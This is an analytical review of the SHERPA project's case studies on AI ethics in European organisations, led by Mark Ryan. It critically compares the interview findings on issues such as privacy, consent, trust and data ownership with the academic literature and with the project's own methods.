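# Mark Ryan's case studies comparing AI ethics research with organisational practice

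## What did the researchers want to learn, and how did they go about it?

AI ethics is the study of the moral questions raised by building and using artificial intelligence, such as whose privacy suffers and who is responsible for a wrong decision. Between 2018 and 2021, members of SHERPA, a research project funded by the European Union, went to organisations that already worked with AI or large data sets and asked people there which ethical problems they saw and what they did about them. Mark Ryan carried out several of the project's ten case studies and led the paper that compared all ten with the academic literature, *Research and Practice of AI Ethics* (Ryan, Antoniou and colleagues, 2021).

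### The gap in 2018

Many documents on AI ethics already existed when the project began. The White House had published two reports on AI in 2016, and parliamentary bodies in Britain and the EU had followed. Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2021), in *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence*, cite a 2019 review that counted 84 sets of ethics guidelines. But Macnish, Ryan and Stahl (2018), who set out the method of the case studies in *Understanding Ethics and Human Rights in Smart Information Systems*, found very little systematic research on what these technologies did in real social settings. Governments were preparing to regulate AI without knowing how well the facts supported either the promised benefits or the feared harms. Ryan and colleagues add that without comparing many industries, nobody could tell whether a problem was specific to one industry or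 common to all.

SHERPA's full title was "Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems – a European perspective". The project used "smart information system" to mean a system that combines AI with the analysis of big data, which the 2021 paper calls "BD + AI". The team chose the term because it was less interested in particular algorithms than in what happens when organisations use them. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the plan also included scenarios, artistic works, a large online survey and a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers several rounds of questions. The University of Twente in the Netherlands led the case studies, which came early in the programme.

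Ryan wrote the government and agriculture cases alone and the sustainable development case with Anya Gregory. His co-authors on the 2021 comparison were Josephina Antoniou, Laurence Brooks, Tilimbe Jiya, Kevin Macnish and Bernd Stahl. Between them, Ryan, Antoniou, Jiya and Macnish had written or co-written eight of the ten cases, so the comparison was largely made by people who had done the interviews.

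The researchers asked how organisations perceive the ethical concerns that come with these systems, and how they deal with them. They expected that some organisations would look for ethical problems and handle them well, some would look and handle them badly, some would look but find none of the problems that existed, and some would never look. They hoped to find examples of all four.

### From sixteen fields to ten cases

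Macnish and his co-authors chose case studies, each a close look at one organisation or a few, although a survey would have reached more people. They did so because the literature already held long lists of possible issues, and they wanted to see what those issues looked like in practice. They knew that a single case covers only a small area, so they ran ten in parallel.

In March and April 2018 the Twente group discussed how to distinguish the cases. It considered sorting them by technical architecture and by type of user, then settled on the field in which an organisation used its system. Brainstorming and a literature review produced 16 fields. Ten became case studies, chosen largely according to the project partners' expertise and contacts. Five others (healthcare, defence and national security, education, transport, and law enforcement) became scenarios, which are stories about likely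 future technology. The team dropped the remaining field, banking, because it could find no one to interview.

The case studies were meant to cover technology in current use and the scenarios technology still to come, but the division was not strict. The sample case that Twente prepared to guide its partners concerned a healthcare project already under way, involving Google DeepMind and the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. Predictive policing was also in use. As a result, the ten case studies include no hospitals, police forces or armies, where an error can damage someone's health or take away their freedom. Ryan and his co-authors attribute the absence of warfare from the interviews to their choice of cases.

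Recruitment also affected which cases were included. A social media organisation agreed to take part and then pulled out, and willing interviewees in the energy sector were hard to find. The participants were therefore partly self-selected, as people willing to talk to strangers about ethics. Some of the field names are also broader than the cases they cover. The "retail and wholesale trade" case is a telecommunications company building software to manage its customer relations, and the "communications, media and entertainment" case is the cybersecurity department of another telecommunications company. The table follows Ryan and colleagues' description of the cases.

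| Case | Field and organisation | Country | Technology | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS1 | Employee monitoring: software company | Cyprus | Internet of Things, data retrieval | 2 from the software design team |
| CS2 | Government: municipality | Netherlands | Machine learning, dashboards | 1 project owner |
| CS3 | Agriculture: large agribusiness | Germany | Machine learning, dashboards | 3 (government affairs, digital farming, sustainability) |
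| CS4 | Sustainable development: two municipalities, a public organisation, a telecoms company | Netherlands, Denmark, Germany, Finland | Language processing, text recognition, data retrieval and sale | 4 (one per organisation) |
| CS5 | Science: large brain research project | United Kingdom | AI, supercomputing, robotics | 3 (biotechnologist, data scientist, ethicist) |
| CS6 | Insurance: two health insurance organisations | Germany | Data retrieval, predictive modelling | 2 (lawyer, compliance officer) |
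| CS7 | Energy: national energy company | Netherlands | No AI; smart meters, some big data | 2 industry experts |
| CS8 | Communications: telecoms cybersecurity department | Finland | Rule-based machine learning | 4 security researchers |
| CS9 | Retail: national telecoms company | Finland | Rule-based machine learning | 1 AI lead for customer relations |
| CS10 | Manufacturing: start-up predicting supply-chain risk | Austria | Predictive analytics on social media data | 2 (chief executive, marketing officer) |

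The energy case, CS7, used no AI, so it provides evidence about smart-meter data but not about algorithms. The authors still include it as one of the ten cases whenever they report how many raised an issue.

### How the team carried out the cases

The partners agreed a shared protocol on 16 August 2018, with common deadlines and questions and a template for the final report. Ryan's agriculture case went first as a pilot and gave the others a model for style and content. Each author read about the field, then about the organisation, before holding the interviews, most of them in the autumn of 2018. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes and took place in person or over Skype. All were in English, although only one of the ten cases was in an English-speaking country.

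The authors loaded the transcripts into NVivo, a program for sorting text. A researcher files passages under a label, or "node", and can later retrieve everything under that label from all the interviews. The starting nodes were the issues identified in the literature review, and authors could add to or amend them. In October 2018 the group met for a two-day workshop to learn the software, code the transcripts and settle practical points, such as whether to file a passage by its idea or by its exact words. Draft reports followed in November. Two academics at Twente reviewed each one, a further quality check came in January 2019, and the finished set went to the European Commission at the end of that month.

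Macnish and colleagues openly describe problems with how they carried out the study. Authors with little or no background in social science wrote six of the ten cases. The team had not agreed on an interviewing method beforehand, so some authors asked the protocol's questions exactly as written while others held looser conversations. Some interviews were one to one, and others resembled small workshops with up to three interviewees. Differences between cases may therefore reflect the interviewers as much as the organisations.

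As a further safeguard, each author sent the draft report to the interviewee to check that it represented their views fairly, but most interviewees were busy and never answered. The team decided that this confirmation was good to have but not essential, since the interviewees had already consented to the interview. That is defensible on grounds of consent, but the accuracy of most cases therefore depends on the researchers' own reading of the transcripts.

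### The interview guide and the checklist

The interview guide, which Ryan and colleagues reprint, has 24 numbered questions. The first questions cover what the system does, whether it works as intended, what data go into it, and whether it sorts people into groups or flags behaviour as abnormal. Later questions cover internal policies, how much insiders and outsiders can see of the system, and the people it affects, including its downsides for them and how long the effects will last.

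Only 18 of the 24 interview questions are distinct. Question 19 repeats question 13 on the impact on stakeholders, questions 20 and 21 split question 15 in two, and questions 22 to 24 repeat 16 to 18 word for word. This looks like an editing slip, though researchers do sometimes repeat a question to test whether an answer is consistent. The question numbers in the template for the final report do not match the printed guide. For example, the template lists the policy questions as 15 and 16, but the guide asks about policies in question 10.

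The word "ethical" does not appear in the interview guide's 24 questions. The guide covers ethics indirectly, through effects on stakeholders, with inequality, fairness, safety and loss of privacy as prompts. Half of the research question was about what organisations do about ethical problems, but no item in the guide addresses this directly. The item on policies comes closest. Interviewers were free to ask more, and some added questions from their background reading.

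Alongside the guide, the authors had a checklist of 17 possible issues, each with a question to explain it:

- privacy, personal data, security and consent;
- inclusion of stakeholders, autonomy, freedom and trust;
- discrimination, power asymmetries, inequality, fairness and justice;
- loss of employment, and military, criminal or other harmful use;
- sustainability and environmental impact.

Socitm, a British association of people who work in public-sector IT, has since adapted the list as practical guidance.

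By the end of the workshop, the 17 issues had become 26. The group added eleven: access to the technology, accuracy of data, accuracy of recommendations, algorithmic bias, economic concerns, human contact, human rights, integrity, ownership of data, responsibility and transparency. It removed two, folding inclusion of stakeholders into access and environmental impact into sustainability. A footnote in the 2021 paper gives these changes in full. The footnote before it counts nine additions, which is the net increase, but lists human rights twice to reach nine.

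Ryan and his co-authors describe the 26 categories as "inductively derived" from the interviews, meaning that they came from what people said. That may be fair for the eleven additions, but the other fifteen were on the list before the interviews began, which matters for any claim that practitioners and academics worry about the same things.

### Twenty-two interviews or forty-two people?

The published accounts differ on the size of the study. Ryan and colleagues report 22 interviews in 13 organisations. Stahl and colleagues, writing about the same ten cases, report interviews with 42 individuals, including at least two in every case, one with technical and one with managerial expertise. Stahl (2021), in *Ethical Issues of AI*, repeats both figures. All five people who wrote the paper reporting 42 also co-wrote the paper reporting 22, and the two journals accepted the papers three weeks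 apart.

The lower figure fits the details better. The table lists 24 interviewees, which is consistent with 22 interviews if a few people were interviewed together, as the methods paper reports for the telecommunications case. The table may also list one person twice. The municipality in CS2 is also one of the four organisations in CS4, and the methods paper describes the government interviewee as a chief technical officer, a title that the 2021 table gives to someone in CS4.

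The table also lists only one interviewee each for CS2 and CS9, below the stated minimum of two per case. Ryan and his co-authors wanted to interview both technical and managerial staff in every case, but organisations often could not spare the time or had no such person. They report that no interviewee in the insurance and energy cases had a specific technical background, while CS1, CS8 and CS9 had only technologists, who said much less about ethics.

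The claim of two interviews per case probably comes from the plan. The target in the protocol is "at least 2" interviews, but a few lines later the minimum is one. According to the main text of the methods paper, one person would be enough if they knew both the technical and the ethical side, though more would be better. The origin of the figure of 42 is unclear. Stahl and his co-authors refer readers to the methods paper for further detail, but it gives no total. The long report on all ten cases is *D1.1 Case studies* (2019), by Macnish, Ryan and colleagues. A summary of it by Ryan, Brey and colleagues (2019), in *Report on Ethical Tensions and Social Impacts*, lists the 26 issues case by case in a table but doesn't give the number of people the team interviewed. The figure may be 24 with its digits swapped, but none of these papers confirms this. The figure of 22 interviews is safer to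 cite because it comes with a breakdown that readers can check.

### What interviews of this kind can establish

Neither number is large enough to support a percentage, and the team did not intend to calculate one. It describes its work as interpretive research, which tries to understand how people see their own situation, not to estimate how common a view is. Interviewees in such a study need not be typical, and they may contradict one another. Ryan and colleagues accept this, and they do not present their interviewees as authorities or any organisation as representative of its industry.

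The protocol is less consistent. It first calls the approach interpretivist, but later describes a "positivist framework" meant to make the cases comparable. Positivist social research borrows its standards from the natural sciences and tries to measure the same thing in the same way each time, while an interpretive interviewer follows the interviewee's lead. A team can partly combine the two by asking common questions and leaving room for digression, but these researchers interviewed in such different ways that the cases are less comparable than the protocol suggests.

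The study can "generalise to theory", an idea that both 2021 papers take from Geoff Walsham, a scholar of information systems. A case can show that a way of thinking exists and how it arises, and so correct or extend a theory that others can test elsewhere. In the insurance case, for instance, one company held that it was responsible to the organisation that supplied the data, not to the people the data described. One interview is enough to show that a company can reason this way, but it would take a survey to find out how many insurers do.

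Having ten cases helps somewhat, because a concern that surfaces in both a Dutch municipality and an Austrian start-up is unlikely to be peculiar to either. But the team picked its organisations for variety and took whoever agreed, so the finding that trust came up in seven of the ten cases can't be generalised to a wider population. Macnish and his co-authors overreach when they call the set the first "large-scale" analysis of its kind across European sectors. It is broad, but most of the sectors are represented by one organisation and between one and four people.

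## What did Ryan find in the organisations he studied himself?

Ryan's three case studies are based on eight formal interviews that he and Anya Gregory conducted between August and November 2018. Two of the interviews were with Amsterdam's city government. The original papers refer to one of these interviewees as "he" and the other as "she", so the project did not count one person twice. Most of the systems were still in development, so the interviewees could say more about planned safeguards than about effects on people outside their organisations.

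### Amsterdam's crowdedness project

Amsterdam had about 850,000 inhabitants in 2018 and received some 18 million visitors a year. In early 2017 its Chief Technology Office began planning DrukteRadar, roughly "crowdedness radar", to predict where crowds would form so that the city could prevent them. For *Ethics of Public Use of AI and Big Data*, Ryan (2019) interviewed the project owner, who made the strategic decisions, and spoke informally with two colleagues, whom he does not quote. The team had postponed the launch from 2018 to spring 2019, so the public could not yet use the system when Ryan studied it.

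The system produced a map coloured green, orange and red. One version showed city departments the number of people per square metre in each district. The other, for residents and tourists, showed how busy particular spots were compared with their usual level at that hour and on that day of the week. Dam Square, in the centre, could therefore appear moderately busy when it was packed. A resident might understand this, but a tourist probably would not. The team also had only a few months of data and could not yet allow for the seasons. The project owner said the team was moving towards the absolute measure, people per square metre.

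The office wanted data from transport operators, Google, three phone networks, Booking.com and Airbnb, banks, tour companies, Facebook and Twitter. The project had "data hunters" to negotiate with outside organisations. In their 2021 comparison, Ryan and colleagues list transport, phone, hotel, tourism and social media data as "retrieved", but the 2019 paper introduces them as data the office wanted and reports refusals. One bank's lawyers opposed a partnership, and some phone companies would not discuss one. City departments also hesitated, partly because of the GDPR and partly because they wanted something in return.

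The project owner said he wanted no personal data and as little data of any kind as the models could run on. The main technical safeguard for privacy was to report any group of fewer than 15 people as zero. Stahl and colleagues classify this as k-anonymity, a rule under which each person in a data set must look the same as at least k − 1 others. Here k is 15. For example, if phone signals showed 230 people in a square, 15 in one side street and 9 in another, the system would report 230, 15 and 0.

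Ryan overstates the protection when he writes that the threshold makes it impossible to identify individuals. If the city also published a total of 254 for the three places, anyone could subtract 230 and 15 and recover the missing 9. Even a group that meets the threshold gives no protection when all its members share the sensitive fact. If all 15 people in the first side street are visiting the same clinic, an observer who knows that a neighbour is among them knows where the neighbour has been. The rule also makes the map less accurate, because a street with 14 people in it looks empty. These weaknesses are tolerable for a map of crowds, but they would matter more if the city reused the data for something else.

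The project also aimed at "data sovereignty", meaning that the city keeps control of data about itself and of the systems that use them. According to the project owner, the municipality owned the data it created, and partners could claim the data they created. For data collected in public space, the city tried to secure ownership by contract. Companies that supplied data had no say in how the team built its models. GovInsider's *Amsterdam's vision for a more responsible digital city* reports a related principle, that data generated in the city are a common good and should be available to citizens. This goes further than ownership, since a city could own its data and still keep them closed.

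Sovereignty was hard to reconcile with the project's need for data. The project owner said that the city had little data on its quieter areas, and that phone companies and Google had much better coverage. Ryan concludes that the project tried to concentrate on internal data to avoid "technological lock-in", a dependence on suppliers that becomes too costly to end. But the interview gives at least as much evidence that the city wanted companies' data and could not get it.

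Ryan's recommendations also go beyond the interview. He proposes that cities should own the data collected in public space, and that they should consider training their own staff before hiring expensive IT companies. Both are reasonable, but one unlaunched project is weak evidence for them. He mentions that the police wanted crowd data to identify potential problem areas, but his analysis of the ethical issues omits this use, even though it is the one most likely to affect someone's freedom.

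Amsterdam later did more of this work itself. ITU's *Why the City of Amsterdam developed its own crowd monitoring technology* describes Public Eye, a system the city created with a consultancy and a design cooperative and then released as open source for other cities to use for free.

### Farm software from an agricultural multinational

For *Agricultural SIS and Ethics* (2019), Ryan interviewed three employees at the headquarters of BASF, the German chemical company, on 22 August 2018. His paper does not name the company, but the project's methods paper does. According to SHERPA's *How Data may Improve Farming*, the software came from the Maglis project of BASF's Crop Protection Division. One of the employees worked in government affairs, one designed the sustainability calculations and one ran the back-end systems. Ryan found one of the three guarded. He interviewed no farmers, and the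 other large agribusinesses he approached either did not reply or pulled out.

The software combined weather data and details of a farmer's fields with the company's own knowledge of crops. It forecast growth, warned of pests and disease, and calculated sustainability measures. Farmers could photograph a leaf, and image recognition would look for signs of disease. A separate tablet application helped the company's advisers recommend products. The farmer's version was free, though the company hoped to charge for it later.

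The interviewees blamed errors mostly on the data. Some farmers kept poor records or took blurred photographs, and purchased weather data could differ from the conditions in a particular field. If the software put a crop at the wrong stage of growth, the farmer could correct it. One interviewee used a different product, a weeding robot, to illustrate the risks of AI. He said that at worst it would destroy crops, but someone would notice within a day or two, and a day's damage was "nearly negligible", though it might not be to the farmer who lost the crop. Ryan could not establish whether the company would accept responsibility for harmful advice, and he recommends that such companies state in their terms of service whether they do.

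#### Who controls the data?

The company held each farmer's name and contact details and the coordinates of the farm and its fields. All three interviewees said that farmers owned their data and could take them to a competitor. Ryan credits the company for this and contrasts it with many others in the industry. However, ownership gives farmers less control than it might seem to. The company also used the data to improve its algorithms, and a farmer who leaves cannot remove what it has already learned from them. Ryan's own literature review also describes contracts under which the farmer owns the data but the company holds a free licence to use them.

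The literature review also includes the worry that agribusinesses will use farm data to sell farmers things they do not need, but Ryan does not apply it to BASF. The company sells crop protection products, and according to the paper, the software was meant to personalise farmers' "exact purchase needs". One interviewee said the aim was to improve farming through better decisions, without more fertiliser. Both may be true, but a company that gives free advice and earns its money from products has a conflict of interest, which Ryan should have asked about.

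The power gap between farmers and the company also comes mainly from Ryan's reading of the literature. The interviewee who talked about bargaining power meant that farmers are weak against supermarkets and food producers, and he presented the software as a way to ease that weakness. The examples of technology companies dominating farmers, such as John Deere forbidding them to repair their own machines, come from the literature. By 2021 Ryan and colleagues were writing that the agricultural case "highlighted" the power differential between farmers and companies. In a later paper on power in agricultural data, Ryan argues that technology providers could work out how much each farmer is willing to pay and use this to push farmers into vulnerable positions. That danger is plausible, but the three interviews contain no evidence of it.

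#### Would the software replace agronomists?

The interviewees did not expect the software to replace agronomists, who advise farmers on crops and soil. An agronomist would recognise a banana leaf at once, but the software could not unless someone had trained it on banana leaves. Many farmers also trusted human advisers more and enjoyed talking to them. Ryan was sceptical, since one purpose of the free software was to save farmers some of the cost of hiring agronomists, and he asks what role agronomists would have if it improved. The interviewees' main reason was the weakness of the software in 2018, and that reason would not apply to better software.

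#### Does ethical technology have to pay?

In the agricultural case, the three interviewees said that farmers were under such financial pressure that they would reject software that brought them no economic benefit, which is the project's most quoted economic claim. Ryan and colleagues see this as a challenge to AI ethics as a whole. They argue that users would reject a system that did not improve economic efficiency even if it were the more sustainable and ethical option, so ethical guidelines will face difficulties unless people can afford to follow them.

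This claim rests on what three employees expected their customers to do. The software was free to farmers, and the company had not yet measured its effects on the North American farmers using it. According to another remark in the same case, no customer had asked for the sustainability functions, but farmers accepted the software more readily once the company explained that it could help them comply with regulations. The case therefore supports the narrower conclusion that people under financial pressure are unlikely to pay for ethics voluntarily, and it suggests that regulators can change what is profitable.

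### Four smart-city projects

"Smart city" is a loose term for a city that uses digital technology to run its services. Ryan and Gregory (2019), in *Ethics of Using Smart City AI and Big Data*, combined four organisations because none of the projects they found was advanced enough to fill a case study alone. They interviewed one person at each:

- In Amsterdam, an adviser on AI described software that reads residents' complaints about matters such as broken streetlights and sends them to the right department.
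- In Copenhagen, a city employee described the City Data Exchange, an online marketplace for data.
- In Hamburg, Deutsche Telekom's project lead described mySMARTLife, an EU-funded pilot with smart street lighting and electric transport.
- In Helsinki, the city's chief digital officer described a chatbot for parking permits.

#### A city's aims and its partner's profit

Copenhagen's municipality and regional council provided the initial funding for the exchange, and Hitachi, the Japanese technology company, supplied the platform. The project ended in 2017 after few sales. Buyers mostly wanted data on how people moved around, which were among the hardest to obtain, and businesses feared that sharing data would make them less competitive. According to the interviewee, the project was losing money and would have ended sooner if it had been purely commercial, but public funding obliged Hitachi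 to continue. He also thought the public partners' concern with value for citizens may have held the exchange back as a business.

In the literature that Ryan and Gregory review, researchers warn of companies steering cities towards their own products. In Copenhagen, the pressure was on the company instead, and public money kept Hitachi in a venture that it would otherwise have left. The case study doesn't include Hitachi's view, since the only interviewee worked for the city.

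He also told the researchers that the exchange had no ethical impact because it was a technical solution to a technical problem. But he said that Hitachi alone controlled the data once a supplier had published them, and that suppliers had to sign that they complied with the GDPR. Ryan and Gregory disagree with him. They treat control of the data as an ethical issue and call for more transparency between public and private partners.

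The company employee in Hamburg made the strongest statement in favour of public control, saying that the city should "own and reign over the data, not a company". His project had so far collected data only from objects such as lamp posts and waste machines, but he expected it to collect personal data later and to face more obstacles then. He also called public involvement the project's "weak spot", because the professionals had started with the technology and consulted residents afterwards.

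#### Chatbots and protected jobs

Helsinki's chatbot, built on IBM's Watson software, was still at the demonstration stage. The city planned to tell users clearly that they were talking to a machine, and anyone who got no useful answer could apply for a permit in the usual way. The chief digital officer said no one would lose their job to the chatbot, because the city had an obligation to protect its employees. Staff were training it to take over routine questions so that they could spend time on work that needed a person. The officer understood that they welcomed the change.

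Ryan and Gregory contrast this with the private sector's need for profit. The protection came from the terms of public employment, so it is little evidence of how the same chatbot would affect jobs in a company. It also covers only current employees, so a city that automates its permits may later hire fewer clerks without dismissing anyone. The researchers did not interview the staff.

Amsterdam and Helsinki both stressed that their systems could do little harm if they failed. Amsterdam had nevertheless arranged for the accountancy firm KPMG to audit its algorithms from November 2018. Helsinki's officer could imagine more serious uses, such as predicting which residents were at risk of poverty and helping them early, but he thought it unethical for the state to intervene in people's lives based on their data without consent. Ryan and Gregory add that later projects could have higher stakes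 than these first ones.

### Do such systems serve the UN's development goals?

In 2015 the members of the United Nations agreed on 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, from ending hunger to acting on climate change. In *The Ethical Balance of Using Smart Information Systems*, Ryan, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) went back to six of the ten cases to ask whether systems that promote these goals also create ethical problems. They found both benefits and problems for each of the six goals they examined.

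| Goal | Case | Hoped-for benefit | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Zero hunger | Agriculture | Higher yields, earlier detection of disease | Large farms and owners of data gain most |
| 3. Good health | Brain research | Better diagnosis and treatment | Hackers could re-identify patients |
| 7. Clean energy | Energy company | More efficient and reliable supply | Loss of household privacy, cyberattacks that spread through the grid |
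| 8. Decent work | Employee monitoring | Higher productivity, less fraud | Surveillance that employees feel unable to refuse |
| 11. Sustainable cities | Amsterdam and the smart cities | Less crowding, better services | Dependence on companies, surveillance |
| 12. Responsible consumption | Agriculture | Less waste of resources | Pollution and habitat damage beyond the farm |

Ryan and his co-authors argue that a good purpose does not make a project ethically sound. Their remedies include open data pools and cooperatives for small farmers, a right for employees to opt out of monitoring, and in-house technical departments for cities. They also suggest using the UN's Sustainable Development Goals to judge whether a technology is acceptable. This works for some of the conflicts. One target under the hunger goal is to double the incomes of small-scale food producers, so software that helped only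 large farms would fall short of it. But none of the 17 goals is about privacy, and they cannot be used to decide how much surveillance is acceptable to make a city less crowded.

Ryan and colleagues conclude that these systems already play "a significant role" in efforts to meet the goals, but the cases do not establish this. They looked for links to the goals in interviews they had already held, and did not measure any effect on hunger, health or energy use. Amsterdam's map had not launched at the time of the interview, Copenhagen's exchange had closed, and the energy company used no AI.

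The 2020 paper also mixes up what interviewees said with what the researchers had read. It attributes to a smart-city interviewee the warning that corporations advising cities may not act "impartially or in the best interests of the city", but in the 2019 paper that sentence is part of the literature review. The Copenhagen city employee's remark that a private company would have ended the loss-making project sooner is misattributed too, to the man from Deutsche Telekom. The 2019 papers are therefore the better source for what practitioners said about companies and cities.

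## Did practitioners raise the same ethical issues as academics?

Ryan and colleagues found "a high level of consistency" between the ten cases and the academic literature. Most of the issues they knew from the literature came up in the organisations, and they name no issue that interviewees raised and academics had missed altogether. But interviewees often used the academics' words to mean something else, and the researchers' methods made agreement likely.

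### How the authors sorted the issues

The authors sorted the literature by how long it is likely to take before anyone can address an issue:

- **Short-term issues** are ones that organisations can probably deal with in systems already in use or under development. Examples are privacy, transparency about how a system processes data, unreliable results and biased algorithms.
- **Medium-term issues** arise when AI becomes part of larger social systems. Examples are surveillance, job losses, unclear responsibility for decisions and the power of a few large companies.
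- **Long-term issues** concern the nature of humanity and reality. Examples are machines that surpass human intelligence, machines with moral status, and people who enhance themselves with implants.

The authors call this sorting a heuristic and accept that some issues fit no single group, such as discrimination, which appears under both the short and the medium term. Only the short-term group is defined by when a solution might come. The medium-term group is about society and the long-term group about philosophy. *Artificial intelligence for human flourishing* (Stahl, Andreou and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same groups but gives them more accurate names that don't mention time: issues specific to machine learning, general questions about living in a digital world, and metaphysical questions.

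For the interviews, Ryan and his co-authors used six clusters instead, which they agreed in discussion and say they could have drawn differently. Stahl and colleagues published a table of which issues arose in which case, and it gives these counts:

| Cluster | Issues, with the number of cases (out of ten) in which each arose |
|---|---|
| Control of data | Privacy 10, security 9, informed consent 7 |
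| Reliability of data | Accuracy of data 6, accuracy of recommendations 5 |
| Justice | Power asymmetries 6, discrimination 5, algorithmic bias 5, justice 4 |
| Economic issues | Economic concerns 4, employment 4, sustainability 2 |
| Role of organisations | Trust 7, responsibility 5 |
| Human freedoms | Human rights 3, autonomy 2, freedom 1 |

The clusters include only 17 of the 26 issues. The other nine are transparency (9 cases), use of personal data (8), access to the technology (7), ownership of data (5), military, criminal or malicious use (4), fairness (3), inequality (3), integrity (2) and human contact (1). The authors discuss some of these within the clusters, such as transparency, which they cover under control of data, but they never report what interviewees said about malicious use.

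### Which issues came up more or less than expected?

Privacy was the only issue that arose in every case. Ryan and colleagues attribute this partly to the GDPR, which had begun to apply a few months before most of the interviews. Interviewees in three cases said that the regulation had made people more aware of privacy or had strengthened the arguments for it. The organisations generally did not see privacy as a serious problem, because they thought they could handle it by following the law.

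Trust, power asymmetries and access to the technology came up often, although the authors thought these issues received less attention in the literature. Employment, autonomy and criminal or malicious use came up far less than the authors expected from the literature. Apart from autonomy, the differences are small. Power asymmetries arose in six cases, and employment and malicious use in four each. Responsibility arose in five, which the authors take as confirmation of its importance in the literature. With so few cases, one interviewee's answers could change whether an issue seemed "frequent" or "neglected".

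The counts also depend on how the team classified what people told them. The table does not mark trust as an issue in the retail case (CS9) or the risk-prediction case (CS10), but Ryan and his co-authors describe concerns about trust in both. It does not mark consent in the brain research case (CS5), although their most worrying example of missing consent comes from that case. It also does not mark power asymmetries in the agriculture case (CS3), which they use to illustrate the issue.

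The telecoms cybersecurity department (CS8) has marks for 18 of the 26 issues, about as many as the four smart-city organisations together, although its interviewees were all technologists and said comparatively little about ethics. A mark may therefore mean little more than that a subject came up. Some smart-city interviewees said privacy was not an issue for them because their data contained nothing personal, but their case still counts towards the ten.

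The authors also report that interviewees paid most attention to short-term issues, less to medium-term ones and hardly any to long-term ones. The table supports the finding about short-term issues. Nine issues are closely tied to machine learning and its data: privacy, personal data, security, transparency, consent, the two kinds of accuracy, bias and discrimination. On average, each of these arose in seven cases, and each of the other 17 issues in fewer than four. Trust and access are the main exceptions. None of the 26 issues is long-term, and Stahl and colleagues found no evidence that any of the organisations treated long-term issues as a current priority.

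### Did they mean the same things?

Ryan and colleagues warn that people who used the same term often understood it differently. Their examples are more informative than the counts, and a tick-box survey would have missed them.

#### Consent in health insurance and brain research

The insurance case (CS6) covered two organisations, which SHERPA's *Insurance, Smart Information Systems and Ethics* describes as a German health insurer and a business intelligence centre for health insurers. One interviewee said that their organisation sought informed consent for every new use of the data it held, but from an insurance company, which it regarded as the owner of the data, rather than from the patients. In medical ethics, informed consent is a person's own agreement to a treatment or a study, whereas here it was permission that one business gave another. Ryan and his co-authors do not specify which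 organisation sought this consent, but it was probably the intelligence centre.

The interviewees also said that they used personal data without consent to detect fraud, as national and EU law allowed. A fraudster would obviously refuse consent, but the exception also means that honest patients may not know that anyone is checking their records.

In the British brain research project (CS5), consent was implied. An interviewee suggested that people may never have clearly agreed to the project's use of their anonymised data, and that some data may have reached the project without their permission or even their knowledge, and acknowledged that this could be a problem. The case study also includes a complaint that privacy concerns were hindering science and adding unforeseen costs. The table gives privacy a single mark in each case, so it doesn't distinguish worries about too much protection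 from worries about too little.

#### Anonymous or only pseudonymous?

In the employee-monitoring case (CS1), the authors found confusion between anonymised data, which nobody can trace back to a person, and pseudonymised data, which someone can, though with difficulty. Suppose a company replaces each employee's name with a number before it analyses their movements around the office. Anyone with the list that matches numbers to names, such as the employer, can still identify everyone, and a colleague might recognise the one person who always arrives at six. The GDPR still treats such data as personal. A developer who believes the data are anonymous will wrongly conclude that the privacy problem has gone.

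#### Trust and transparency for whom?

Concerns about trust also varied across the seven cases in which it arose and the two unmarked ones. In the insurance case, health insurers trusted the system and could give feedback on how it used their data. In the energy case (CS7), trust depended on whether customers could refuse to let the company use their data. The retail telecoms company wanted customers to trust its network and was trying to keep out fake mobile phone base stations.

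Transparency varied in the same way. Staff in the insurance and risk-prediction cases understood how their organisations used data, but the public did not. The companies in CS9 and CS10 considered this secrecy necessary to compete in their markets. However, the interviewee in CS9 warned that secrecy, poor public education and the speed of change would together make public accountability very difficult. In the brain research project, even many of the interviewees did not know where their data or algorithms came from.

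#### A human rights clause in a start-up

The Austrian start-up in CS10 searched social media for signs of strikes, protests and political upheaval that could delay its customers' supplies. It had a human rights policy because the Austrian government required one as a condition of public funding. Under this policy, the company would not give any party exclusive rights to its data on social unrest unless that party would use them to reduce the risk of suppression or to protect human rights.

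Ryan and colleagues see the policy as evidence that rules imposed from above can work, and that such systems can help identify and prevent abuses. The policy does show that a funding condition can produce a written commitment, but the clause restricts only exclusive sales. As quoted, it would not stop the company from selling the same warnings to several customers, including a government that wanted to break up a protest or an employer that wanted to break a strike.

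The researchers review literature on a different danger, that people who know they are under surveillance will speak and assemble less freely. Their checklist defined "freedom" as covering speech, censorship and assembly. But the table has a mark for freedom only in the energy case, not for the company that monitored protests.

### Did the method produce the agreement?

One weakness of the comparison is that Ryan and his colleagues did not measure how often academics discussed each issue. They describe their literature review as based on their own understanding of the field, and as neither structured nor comprehensive, so their statement that an issue received "less attention in the literature" is an impression. It also conflicts with other parts of the paper, where they call trust "a key term" in the debate on AI ethics and cite several works on the power of governments and large companies.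 They could have chosen a set of publications and counted how many discussed each of the 26 issues.

On the practitioners' side, 15 of the 26 issues came from the team's own checklist. The interview guide also included two questions about transparency and one about personal data collected without consent, and it gave loss of privacy as an example of a cost. That makes it less surprising that transparency arose in nine cases and privacy in ten. The result for access is also doubtful, because the team counted "inclusion of stakeholders" as part of it and the guide included a question about whether the people affected had any say in the system.

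Prompting does not explain everything. The guide also mentioned inequality and fairness, but each arose in only three cases. The authors reply that they did not start from an ethical theory and that they let further issues emerge from the interviews. The interviewers evidently could pick up issues that were not on their checklist, since the 11 issues added later arose in 4.7 cases on average, close to the 5.0 for issues from the checklist.

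This reply does not help with the long-term issues, because the checklist contained none and the interview guide asked about a particular system in a particular organisation. Someone who runs a chatbot for parking permits has no reason to bring up superintelligence in such an interview, whatever they think about it. Ryan and his co-authors suggest that user organisations rarely mentioned long-term questions partly because they have very little influence over them. That is a plausible explanation of what organisations work on, but it does not explain what their employees believe. The interviews show that such questions played little or no part in running these systems in 2018, but not that practitioners had considered and dismissed them.

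Sorting the issues by time also nearly guarantees the result. If short-term issues are by definition the ones that organisations can address now, we would expect organisations to talk about them most. The authors partly concede this when they call the pattern "not very surprising" and attribute it to short-term issues being accessible locally.

The classification also understates what an organisation can do about some medium-term issues. The authors give unemployment as an example of an issue that a single organisation has less influence over, but the employers in the insurance and Helsinki cases could decide what happened to their own workers. An interviewee in the insurance case said that the system was designed to replace fraud investigators, and did not say whether they would keep their jobs or be retrained. Helsinki, by contrast, had promised to protect its staff.

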